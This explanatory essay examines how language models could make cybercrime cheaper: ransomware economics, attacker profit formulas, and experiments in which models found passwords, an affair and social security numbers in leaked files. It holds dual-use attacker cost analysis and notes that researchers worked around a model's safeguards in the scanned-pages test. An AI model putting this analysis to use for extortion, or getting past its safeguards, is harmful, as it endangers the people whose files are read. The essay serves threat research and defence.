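# How language models could change the business model of cybercrime

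## How does cybercrime make money today?

Cybercrime for profit is the use of computers and networks to defraud people, steal from them or extort money from them. Fraud brings in the most. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025, including $8.6 billion from fake investments and $3 billion from fraud through business email. Extortion accounts for far less of the reported losses, but the contents of a victim's files matter most there, because the criminal's income depends on what the victim would pay to get the files back or keep them private.

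Finding that out requires reading the files, which AI systems can now do. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images and audio, that can read material and answer questions about it. Developers measure and price its use in tokens, units of text that average about four characters in English, so a 2,000-character email is roughly 500 tokens. An agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this works in programming. The model writes a request, such as to read a certain file, ordinary software carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Many developers keep their models on their own machines, where they can watch for abuse, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's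 supervision.

### From break-in to spent money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. Different people often do different parts of the work in an attack.

Somebody must first get into the victim's network. Initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the way in to other hackers, according to The Record's *Russian hacker who helped Yanluowang ransomware gang gets nearly 7-year prison sentence*. Prosecutors used this term for Aleksei Volkov, a Russian from St Petersburg who got into networks for the Yanluowang ransomware group and others between July 2021 and November 2022. A federal court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison for ransomware schemes*.

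The average price of this kind of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to a glut of access from stolen passwords and automated break-ins, much of which is hard to use. Verified access to a large company's network with broad privileges still sells at a premium. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in cryptocurrency payments to access brokers in 2025. The tracked total for 2020 was about $1 million, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Brokers also buy from one another, and many attackers break in without using a broker, so the $14 million is only a rough guide to what ransomware groups spend on access.

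The typical buyer is an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a ransomware group's software and shares the proceeds with the group. The affiliate explores the victim's network, copies files and sets off the encryption. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of online crime by the European police agency Europol, lists other services the group supplies: storage for stolen data, help with negotiation, money laundering, and a leak site, a web page where the group publishes the files of victims who refuse to pay. Europol says affiliates rent these services because running them takes a lot of resources. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom. Suppliers also run legal risks. A US court sentenced Maksim Silnikau, who created and ran the Ransom Cartel operation, to 16 years in prison for attacks on at least 18 companies, according to ThaiCERT's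 *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026).

In this trade, called cybercrime as a service, specialists rent or sell each part of an attack to other criminals. Not every group depends on it. Europol describes public programmes that almost anyone can join, semi-closed ones that recruit selectively, and closed groups whose members have probably worked together for years and do nearly everything themselves.

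In Volkov's case, the people who used his access demanded cryptocurrency, sometimes tens of millions of dollars' worth. In return, they offered to restore the victim's data and keep quiet about the hack and the stolen files. Some victims paid, and Volkov took a share, according to the Justice Department statement in ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. The group posted the files of victims who did not pay.

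After a ransom demand, a negotiator presses the victim to pay. The prosecution of Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who lived in Moscow and worked for a group best known as Karakurt, shows unusually clearly what that job involves. He did not break into systems himself. Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026) reports that he went through the stolen data, researched the victim companies and used sensitive personal information to push for payment. In one case he used children's health records stolen from a healthcare provider. When the provider refused to pay, he urged his colleagues to leak or sell the records so that future victims would be afraid. His fee was 10% of the ransoms he negotiated, according to SecurityWeek's *Karakurt Ransomware Negotiator Sentenced to Prison*. So criminals already pay people to read stolen files, and some now sell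 this analysis as a separate service. Since August 2025 the DragonForce group has offered affiliates an analysis of their stolen data, along with call scripts and draft letters, for a fee that Europol says can exceed 20% of the ransom.

Bitcoin still dominated ransomware payments, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Investigators can follow Bitcoin transactions on a public ledger, so somebody has to turn the ransom into money that the criminal can safely spend. Zolotarjovs moved his own pay through several cryptocurrency wallets and eventually pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and wire fraud, the US Department of Justice said. Others use professional launderers. Police have dismantled AudiA6, a laundering network with links to ransomware gangs, according to a summary published alongside Cointelegraph's *Ransomware attacks surge 50% in 2025,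 ransom payments decline*. Safe spending can also depend on well-placed connections. Karakurt's members included former Russian police officers, and its leaders avoided both taxes and military service, according to ITPro's *Ransomware negotiator sentenced for role in major cyber crime group*.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives a median ransom payment of $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026, based on cases the incident-response firm supported. From a ransom of that size, an affiliate on Qilin's terms would keep $320,000 to $340,000, and the software supplier would get the rest. A negotiator on Zolotarjovs's terms would cost $40,000. Access at the average price would cost $439, about 0.1% of the ransom. This split is rough because the terms come from different groups, and access to a company that can pay $400,000 probably costs well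 above the average. But even at several times the average price, access would cost a small fraction of the ransom. Unless the broker negotiates a share, as Volkov did, most of the money goes to the people who carry out the attack and bargain with the victim.

### Selling files back, and selling silence

The demand in the Yanluowang case is an example of double extortion, in which attackers encrypt files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. Most ransomware groups still do both, according to Europol, but they now rely more on the threat to publish. Companies have become better at coping with data loss. A company that can restore its files from a backup has little reason to pay for their return, but the backup doesn't stop the attackers from publishing the stolen copies.

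In data-only extortion, criminals steal data and threaten to publish it, without encrypting the victim's files. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reconstructs how the Cl0p group developed a mass version in early 2021. The group broke in through previously unknown flaws in a file-transfer product that many organisations used. The exploit, the ready-made code for using those flaws, reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. Cl0p copied data from more than 100 organisations and then extorted each one. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter paid, which would have brought the group tens of millions of dollars. Cl0p has since run four more campaigns in the same way, the latest at the end of 2025.

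Data-only extortion saves labour, since deploying encryption across a company's network is slow and costly. But it gives victims less reason to pay, because they can test a decryption key but can't check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. Most victims now refuse to pay. In 2026 somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which specialises in this method, and Coveware reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

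### How ransomware became profitable

Criminals tried to extort money through computers long before they earned much from it. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that such extortion took off in the late 2010s and that new technology had little to do with it. The attacks of that period used many of the same elements as banking malware, which had been around for nearly a decade. Lyne and MacColl instead point to six changes in how criminals ran the business.

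Criminals stopped targeting individuals and went after organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. They also began to run attacks by hand, with an attacker inside the victim's network deciding which data to steal and setting the opening demand to suit the victim. This was probably only worthwhile against organisations, because few households could pay enough to cover hours of a skilled criminal's time. Working by hand also limited how many victims a group could handle. Lyne and MacColl note signs that Cl0p struggled to manage all its victims when it later took data relating to over a thousand of them at once.

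Their third change is specialisation, which turned each part of an attack into something a criminal could buy. Hughes and colleagues start this history much earlier, in the 1980s, when a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and did their own break-ins. Later a market grew up in tools that were hard to use, and customers needed so much help that sellers found it more profitable to do the work themselves and charge for the result. Some parts of the business then needed only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill. In their account, the usual obstacle to growth is the boring work of administration, customer management and cashing out, all of which police and defenders try to make harder.

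Some groups also began to organise themselves like companies, which allowed them to grow. Karakurt had leaders from an earlier group, Conti, and a man whose main job was to pressure victims. The group also used its members' access to Russian government databases to vet recruits. The fifth change was cryptocurrency, which gave criminals a cheap, direct way to collect payment from anyone.

The last of the six factors is branding. A well-known name frightens victims and can also persuade them that the group keeps its bargains, which matters when they have only a criminal's word to go on. Play, a group active since before 2025, claims to guarantee the secrecy of its deals. Branding looks weaker today than it may have been in the late 2010s, because a name that lasts a few months cannot build much of a reputation for honesty. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, many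 of them short-lived. CyberScoop reports that Karakurt's crew signed its ransom notes with at least six different names. No single group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026.

In their short historical commentary, Lyne and MacColl do not try to measure how much each change contributed, which would be hard because several of the changes reinforced one another. Their case that business methods mattered more than malware is still persuasive, because the malware existed before the profits did. The second change is the one most relevant to language models, because choosing what to steal and what to demand takes skilled reading, which people have had to do one victim at a time.

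### How much money the trade takes in

Ransomware groups received about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis, which adds up payments to cryptocurrency wallets it has tied to such groups. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports that a competitor, TRM Labs, estimates ransom payments for the same year at about $850 million. The two firms have separate data, so the closeness of their estimates is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right.

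The trend in ransomware payments is less certain. Chainalysis reports an 8% fall in 2025, from $892 million in 2024. But its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and the total grew as analysts tied more wallets to criminals. The 2023 total grew too. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* put it at $1.1 billion, and a year later *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025) put it at $1.25 billion. The first estimate for 2025 is slightly higher than the first estimate for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million, so the fall from 2024 may disappear, but the drop from the 2023 peak is large enough to be real.

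Official figures are far lower. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32.3 million. Thirty-two payments of the average size in Coveware's latest quarter would exceed that total, which the FBI itself calls "artificially low". It normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims report no loss figure, and others report to a local FBI office instead and are not counted. The FBI's total for 2024 was just over $12 million, according to *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses* (Matishak, 2026), so reported losses more than doubled in a year when the payments traced by Chainalysis barely changed.

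Sources disagree about the typical ransom too. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) points out that Chainalysis reports a rise in the median payment from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, while the telecoms company Verizon reports that the median continued a decline of several years. Coveware's $400,000 is almost seven times Chainalysis's median, perhaps because small firms that pay small ransoms seldom hire a specialist to help. Counts of attacks are no more reliable, since most come from the criminals' own leak sites. The number of claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, but the incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites.

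These totals don't measure the damage cybercrime does. Chainalysis reports that one 2025 attack on a car manufacturer did an estimated $2.5 billion of economic harm, about three times what all ransomware groups together are known to have collected that year.

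## Why have attackers had to choose between many victims and careful attention to each?

Few people are worth hours of a criminal's attention, so criminals who target the general public mostly send everyone the same message. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the economics of this long before language models could read a stranger's email.

### Why mass attacks usually win

In 2010, many of the internet's nearly two billion users neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) explained this by how attackers' costs grow with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, such as spam, the attacker treats every victim alike, so each additional victim adds little to the cost. In a targeted attack, the attacker spends effort on each victim separately, so attacking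 twice as many people costs twice as much.

Spending time on each target greatly reduces how many people an attacker can reach. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumes the spammer broke even. A targeted attacker who spent an hour on each person, with her time valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for $2,800. To earn as much as the spammer, she would have to make about 900,000 times as much from each person she attacked.

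An attacker who targets individuals could try to succeed more often. In one experiment that Herley cites, personal details raised the success rate of phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information, from 16% to 72%. But that 4.5-fold improvement barely narrows a 900,000-fold gap. Spammers can't afford much personalisation either. Even if it made their emails 4.5 times as successful, the extra cost would have to stay below about $0.00002 per email. That is too little to pay for any human labour, so a mass attack has to be automated.

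A targeted attacker also has to compete with mass attacks, which flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers and push down their value, while an hour of her work costs the same as before. To compensate, she has to pick victims who are worth far more than average. This only works if value is concentrated in a few people and she can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. But she can't tell what the contents of somebody's computer are worth until she looks, so targeted attackers leave alone everyone who isn't visibly valuable. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley told a conference in 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

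Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, applied the same reasoning to defence. A person with a determined enemy is only as safe as their weakest precaution, and security advice often assumes this is true for everyone. But an attacker who goes after a million people has to make a profit on average, across the careful and the careless. In their example, a pet dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. A person who uses their dog's name as a password is therefore protected by the many people who don't, but only while such information is expensive to find.

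Learning about victims is only one of an attacker's expenses. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts every step from choosing victims to turning access into money, and argues that the last step is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A thief with a stolen bank password therefore needs a money mule, someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules, not passwords, limits the business.

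### A formula for the attacker's profit

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce the attacker's problem to one line:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

They adapted it from Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, whose attacker collects a ransom from each victim who pays and has to cover the cost of developing the ransomware and of running the attack. In the shorter version, "profit per exploit" hides everything the attacker spends on individual victims. Since language models change exactly that spending, it helps to write it out:

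profit = N(qR − c) − F

Here N is the number of victims, q is the chance that a victim pays, and R is what the attacker keeps from a payment. The per-victim cost, c, includes expenses such as reading a victim's files, negotiating and collecting payment. The attacker pays the fixed cost, F, only once, however many victims there are, for example to find a software flaw.

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) has a similar formula, but it subtracts c only for the victims who pay. That suits malware that encrypts files automatically and needs the criminal's attention only when a victim pays. An attacker who wants to read victims' files has to do so before knowing who will pay, so here c is subtracted for every victim.

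The expression qR − c is the average gain from one more victim. Profit is zero when N(qR − c) equals F, so the number of victims needed to break even is:

N = F / (qR − c)

This only works if qR is larger than c. Otherwise the attacker loses money on each victim, and more victims mean a bigger loss.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of victims pay and the attacker keeps $1,000 from each payment. The average victim is then worth $10. If a person reads each victim's files at a cost of $200, the attacker loses $190 per victim. If a language model reads them for $2, the attacker gains $8 per victim and would recover a fixed cost of $40,000 after 5,000 victims.

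Besides reading the files, the attacker has to contact victims and collect payment. If that cost a further $15 per victim, the gain of $8 would become a loss of $7, and adding more victims would only increase the total loss. The attacker could avoid this by contacting only the people whose files look promising, but the profit would then depend on how well the model chose them. If it picked out a tenth of the victims, and that tenth included everyone who would have paid, the added cost would average $1.50 across all the victims, leaving a gain of $6.50 per victim.

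In the example, cheap reading makes the most difference for victims whose average value to the attacker is between $2 and $200. Below that range even the model costs too much, and above it a person could already do the reading at a profit. Most companies are well above it. Coveware reported a median ransom of $400,000 for its recent cases, and at that amount even a one-in-ten chance of payment is worth $40,000 to the attacker.

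Estimates of real costs are scarce and rough. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) calls the cost of a ransomware attack "very opaque and highly variable", and uses a figure of $4,200 per attack. If 56% of victims pay, the attacker has to demand at least $7,500 to make a profit. Including attacks that fail before the attacker can demand a ransom nearly doubles that minimum, to about $13,900.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed calculation. In spear phishing, each target gets a deceptive email written for them personally, and Herley counted it among the attacks that do not scale. The researchers built an automated system for an experiment with 101 volunteers. Each email took one minute of a person's time and about five cents in non-labor costs, compared with 30 minutes for human experts. Recipients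 clicked on the links in both the automated and the expert emails about 54% of the time.

They put the cost of developing the system at $16,120 and the income from a successful deception at $136. The remaining unknown was how often a click leads to money. If 7.9% of clicks lead to money, the attacker breaks even at 2,832 targets. At 2.35%, breaking even takes 9,878 targets, and at 0.6% it takes 45,860. The formula above gives the same results with a per-victim cost of about nine cents (the five cents plus a minute's work at the global average wage).

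So personal attention to each target has become very cheap, at least for writing emails, but it still costs much more than spam. Five cents is about 2,500 times the extra cost that Herley's spammer could have afforded, so the attack needs targets worth much more than the average spam recipient.

Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits from phishing, but they found no credible figures for how often clicks lead to money, so they used three rates at which legitimate businesses turn website visitors into customers. They also left out the work that follows a click, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high. At the lowest of the three rates, the attacker makes a profit of about 35 cents per email, and twenty minutes of follow-up for each click would cancel that out, even at a low wage.

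### The cost of pursuing the wrong people

A false positive is a file, flaw or victim that looks valuable to the attacker but is not. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the effort wasted on false positives determines which attacks are worth making. Suppose a successful attack brings a net gain of G and an unsuccessful one loses C. Attacking everybody is profitable only if the share of worthwhile victims is larger than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are worthwhile victims, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the loss from a failure.

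Herley uses this to explain why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to keep up. A more believable email would draw more replies, mostly from people who would see through the story later, after wasting the scammer's time. An absurd tale of West African millions puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay. Herley infers this from the incentives and the wording of the emails. He has no testimony from scammers, and some of them may just have copied a script that worked.

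An attacker looking through stolen files has the same problem. Suppose that 1 victim in 1,000 is worth pursuing, and that a detector catches 90% of those victims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 victims, 100 are worth pursuing, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged victims, or about 2%, are worth pursuing. The detector is seldom wrong about any one victim, but so few are worth pursuing that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones.

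The cost of those mistakes depends on the price of investigating each one. The table uses the same invented prices as before, $200 if a person investigates and $2 if a language model does, and leaves out the cost of running the detector.

| Cost of pursuing one victim | Cost per worthwhile victim found, pursuing only those flagged | Cost per worthwhile victim found, pursuing everyone |
|---|---|---|
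| $200 | $11,300 | $200,000 |
| $2 | $113 | $2,000 |

Each worthwhile victim would have to bring in more than $11,300 if a person did the work, but only $113 if a model did, even though the detector is equally inaccurate in both cases. At $2 per attempt, the attacker could even skip the detector, provided that each worthwhile victim brought in more than $2,000.

In April 2023, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied this reasoning to Herley's scammers in *LLMs and Phishing*, published in Schneier on Security. They argued that the labour of talking people into sending money limits these scams far more than the number of replies does. If a model did the talking, a scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. He would no longer need a ridiculous story to keep most people away, so he could write a subtler one and pursue everyone who replied. This was a forecast, and it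 assumed that a model could keep persuading a victim until they paid.

When failed attempts are cheap, an attacker can also survive a run of bad luck more easily. Herley describes an attacker who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000. He has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 on 1,000 attempts without a success, and he then can't tell whether he was unlucky or his plan is bad. At two cents an attempt, he would have spent $20 and could carry on.

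A model might also recheck the victims it flagged. If the second check were as accurate as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would cut the 5,085 flagged victims to about 331. Of these, 81 would be worth pursuing, raising the share from 2% to 24%. This estimate is optimistic, because a model that misreads a joke between friends as a confession will often misread it again.

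Herley described another obstacle as a Catch-22. An attacker needs many examples of rare victims to build a good detector of them, but needs a good detector to find that many examples. Language models solve part of this problem because they can recognise a password or an affair without any examples from the attacker. Willingness to pay is harder to recognise, because a person's files may show what they have to hide without showing whether they would pay a stranger to hide it. An attacker can probably learn that only by asking many people for money.

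### What Carlini and colleagues predict

Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors, who work at the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at two universities, argue that attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. A model that can read and adapt without human help would let attackers do both. From this they make two predictions, each about a different part of the formula.

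One possible attack is tailored extortion at scale. Ransomware attackers charge victims to recover their files because nearly everyone wants their files back. Carlini and colleagues think it highly unlikely that file recovery is what any given person would pay most for. A model could search a victim's messages, photos and recordings for something more valuable, such as a secret. In the formula, this would raise q, R or both, while raising c only slightly.

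A few months later, Carlini (2025) made the case more strongly in *Are large language models worth it?* In a passage that Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes, he gives the examples of an affair, a lie on a CV and cheating in a school exam. He writes that each is unlikely for a particular person, but that very likely everybody has something of the kind.

For this to work, the files have to contain a secret, the model has to find it for less than the average victim is worth, and the victim has to be willing to pay. Contact, bargaining and collection must also be cheap, or their cost will wipe out the gain, as the $15 did in the example. The experiments in the 2025 paper test whether models can find sensitive material and how much that costs. They involve no victims or demands, so they don't show whether victims would pay or what collection would cost.

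The other prediction concerns programs with few users, which attackers have mostly ignored and which the research literature calls the long tail. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so the popular program is the better investment. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if an attack costs even $1,000 to prepare, the attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. If a model could find simple flaws cheaply, F would fall, and so would the number of victims needed to break even.

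This prediction assumes that the flaws are real and that the attacker can turn them into a working attack and reach the program's users. It also assumes a positive gain per victim, since even a free flaw is worthless if qR is less than c. A program with few users also limits income. At $8 per victim, a program with 1,000 users could bring in at most $8,000.

Herley's model shows how much the variety of software has protected people. In one example, Herley splits a group of vulnerable people into 20 smaller groups, each open to a different attack. An attacker using the most profitable strategy then finds 17 times fewer victims, although nobody has become more secure, because worthwhile victims are rarer in each search and the attacker has to be much choosier. In the same model, making each pursuit 20 times cheaper would roughly cancel this effect. The attacker would still have to prepare 20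 attacks instead of one, though, so little-used software becomes an attractive target only if both costs fall.

The predictions support each other, since a program with few users is a better target if attackers can make more from each user. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2025 that the attacks they described probably still cost too much to be profitable. They expected that to change soon because models, unlike human labor, get cheaper over time.

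### How much do a model's mistakes cost?

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models' tendency to make things up would hardly matter to a criminal business built on them. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, they write, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value.

Errors reduce profit by a larger share than income, because the costs stay the same. In the earlier example, losing a tenth of the payments cuts the average value of a victim from $10 to $9. Reading still costs $2, so the gain falls from $8 to $7, or by 12.5%. If the costs were $9 per victim, the same errors would wipe out the profit. An attack with a wide margin can stay profitable despite many mistakes. The attacks that language models might newly make worthwhile are likely to start with narrow margins, since they were unprofitable before.

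The 10% also describes a fairly good case, in which nine out of ten attempts are based on something real. With rare targets, the share that is real can be far lower, as with the detector that was right 2% of the time. The paper's own tests fell between these rates. Of 210 images that a model flagged as financially sensitive, 12 were (about 6%), and of 54 software flaws that a model reported, 19 were real (about 35%). People checked the results in both tests, but when the paper calculates how valuable a stolen password must be to justify using a model, it assumes that human checking costs nothing.

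Carlini and colleagues expect the cost of false positives in software to fall to nearly zero once models can test the flaws they report. That is plausible, because a test can show whether an attack works. A secret that could be used for blackmail is harder to verify from stolen files alone, and the attacker may learn of a mistake only from the victim. A victim threatened with exposure of an affair that never happened has no reason to pay, and the threat reveals the break-in.

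## How well and how cheaply can a model find valuable secrets in stolen files?

Carlini and colleagues tested models on real emails, photos, recordings and scanned documents. They assumed the attacker already controlled the victim's computer. They measured what a model could find there and, in most tests, how much it cost to have the model read the files.

### Passwords and card numbers

Most of the tests used material from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. About half a million emails sent and received by 150 of its employees have been published. The researchers first looked for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords, credit card numbers and US social security numbers. Companies already scan their own files for these with conventional software, so the researchers compared the models with one such scanner from Google.

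The scanner found just over 300 passwords with a precision just under 70%, so about three in ten of its reports were wrong. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. But the scanner processed the whole collection for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

The researchers calculated that the model is worth the extra money if a password sells for more than $0.40 or a card number for more than $4.48. The card figure is higher because the emails contained few card numbers. At $4.48 each, selling roughly 13 to 22 of them would cover an extra cost of $60 to $100.

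These break-even values probably don't apply to modern email. Enron's staff emailed each other passwords far more often than people do now, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying much on the exact counts. The comparison between the two tools is more reliable, since both searched the same messages.

The model's advantage over the scanner was larger in some other languages. The researchers took 1,000 of the documents, half of them containing passwords, and used software to translate them into other languages (the paper says ten but lists nine). In French, German, Russian and Spanish, the scanner did about as well as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21. The model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. Real correspondence in those languages might be harder for the model to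 read than translated English, but the test suggests that a criminal no longer needs separate staff or software for each country.

### From patterns to meaning

A scanner can recognise a card number by its format, and it often finds a password because the word "password" is next to it. Evidence of an affair has no set format and may be scattered across dozens of ordinary messages that mean little on their own. A reader has to work out the relationships between the people in them.

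To see whether a model could do this, Carlini and colleagues sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, describe the people each employee wrote to. The model concluded, correctly according to the researchers, that one married employee was having an affair with a colleague. He discussed groceries and errands with one correspondent, who appeared to be his wife. He and the colleague exchanged flirtatious emails and arranged secret meetings.

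None of the other models tested could find the affair reliably, and this one was expensive. Using it to read all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox, which is not much less than paying a person. The half a million emails average about 3,300 per employee. Someone who skimmed each email for ten seconds would need about nine hours per mailbox, which comes to $67 at $7.25 an hour, the minimum wage in Herley's spam example. Halving that cost would not be enough to make a targeted attack scalable.

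There is also much less evidence here than for passwords, where the researchers had hundreds of finds and an error rate. They report a single affair, and don't say how many of the model's other descriptions were wrong or how many secrets it missed.

### Photos, recordings and scanned pages

Carlini and colleagues knew of no public collection of images from people's own devices, so one of them supplied 540 photos taken on a phone in 2024. An open-weight model described each photo, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The models recovered family members' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions from scanned personal documents. They also worked out where the author had travelled, though simpler software could have read some of that from the data phones store with each picture. The most sensitive find was medical information on a scanned invoice.

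The researchers also gave a Google model 680 recorded business phone calls from Enron's records, about 23 hours of audio in total. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company and a handful of remarks about illegal acts and secret codes or card numbers. In one call, a speaker asks staff to get "a little creative" and invent a reason for a shutdown that evening. The run cost at most $15, or about 65 cents per hour of audio.

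The researchers also tested a model on 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, which the US government released in March 2025. Some pages were typed and some handwritten, and many were hard to read. The model reported 767 different social security numbers, of which 708 were correct. A conventional pipeline, which turns each page into text and then searches the text, found 142.

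The pipeline's text-recognition program read only 369 of the numbers correctly, and the scanner then missed 227 of those. Scanners look for nearby words such as "social security number", and the conversion had sometimes garbled those words or moved them away from the number. The language model worked from the image of the page, so it could still tell which words and numbers belonged together. Even after the researchers had worked around its safeguards, it refused to transcribe 1,067 images, about 1% of the total. The researchers give no cost for this test. Several pages held hundreds of numbers each, so the count of numbers is a poor measure of how often a scanned page contains anything valuable.

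### What a find costs when secrets are rare

The cost of reading matters less to an attacker than the cost of each useful discovery, which varied enormously between the tests.

| Material and what the model looked for | Cost of reading in 2025 | Correct finds | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails, for passwords | $60 to $100 | at least 570 | under $0.20 |
| 680 recordings, for incriminating conversations | up to $15 | 3 | up to $5 |
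| 1 million web images, for financial documents | about $10,000 | 12 | about $830 |
| 150 mailboxes, for personal secrets | several thousand dollars | 1 reported | several thousand dollars |

The web images were the hardest case. Carlini and colleagues drew a million at random from LAION, a public collection of 5 billion images, and ran them through a model for about one cent each. Of the 210 images it flagged, only 12 were financially sensitive, and 187 were harmless pictures such as stock photos and mock credit cards. The paper describes the other 11 only as incorrectly classified.

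False positives, which usually make searches for rare targets expensive, added little to the cost here because a person could check the 210 flagged images in an hour or two. Almost all of the $10,000 went on processing the 999,790 images that the model did not flag. A more accurate model would therefore save little, unless it also found documents that this one missed. The attacker needs either a cheaper model or files where secrets are more common. Searching files where secrets are ten times as common reduces the cost per find as much as using a model at a tenth of the price.

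Personal devices are probably a much better place to find valuable secrets than the open web, because few people post documents like bank statements publicly. At one cent each, the 540 phone photos would have cost $5.40 to read, and they included a medical invoice and several identity details. But one person's phone can't show how common such documents are, and an attacker who searches a thousand phones must also pay to read the ones that contain nothing valuable.

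### How reliably do models infer private facts?

Other researchers have measured how often a model is right when it draws conclusions about someone's life, which Carlini and colleagues did not measure. They mostly used public posts, which are easier to study ethically than stolen files.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that reads everything a pseudonymous user has written and compiles a profile. They ran it on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. Using GPT-4, it inferred about 86 personal attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships. In one case, it took a man's worry about fitting into a small sports car as a hint about his height.

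Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 of the system's inferences. They agreed with every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and about 98% of its inferences were rated that high. At lower ratings, they agreed with 85% to 93%. The system was more than 120 times faster than human profilers and cost about a fiftieth as much. The researchers could confirm that the inferences followed from what people had written, but not that they were true, because the users were pseudonymous and may have been joking or lying.

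*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6.

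People who publish a link to their real name are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide, and an attacker with stolen files usually knows whose they are. The result is still relevant to stolen files, because finding a secret in a mailbox also means combining small clues from many messages. Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would. The agent lowered the cost of work that could take a person hours.

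Voice recordings and photo collections can reveal things that a transcript or a single photo would not. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 audio models on eight sensitive attributes and reports that the open-source ones identified a speaker's gender correctly about 93% of the time. Accuracy collapsed when the models got only a transcript, so they were relying on the voice itself. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a test set for inferring attributes from a person's whole photo collection. Everyday video had received little study by late 2025, according to *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025).

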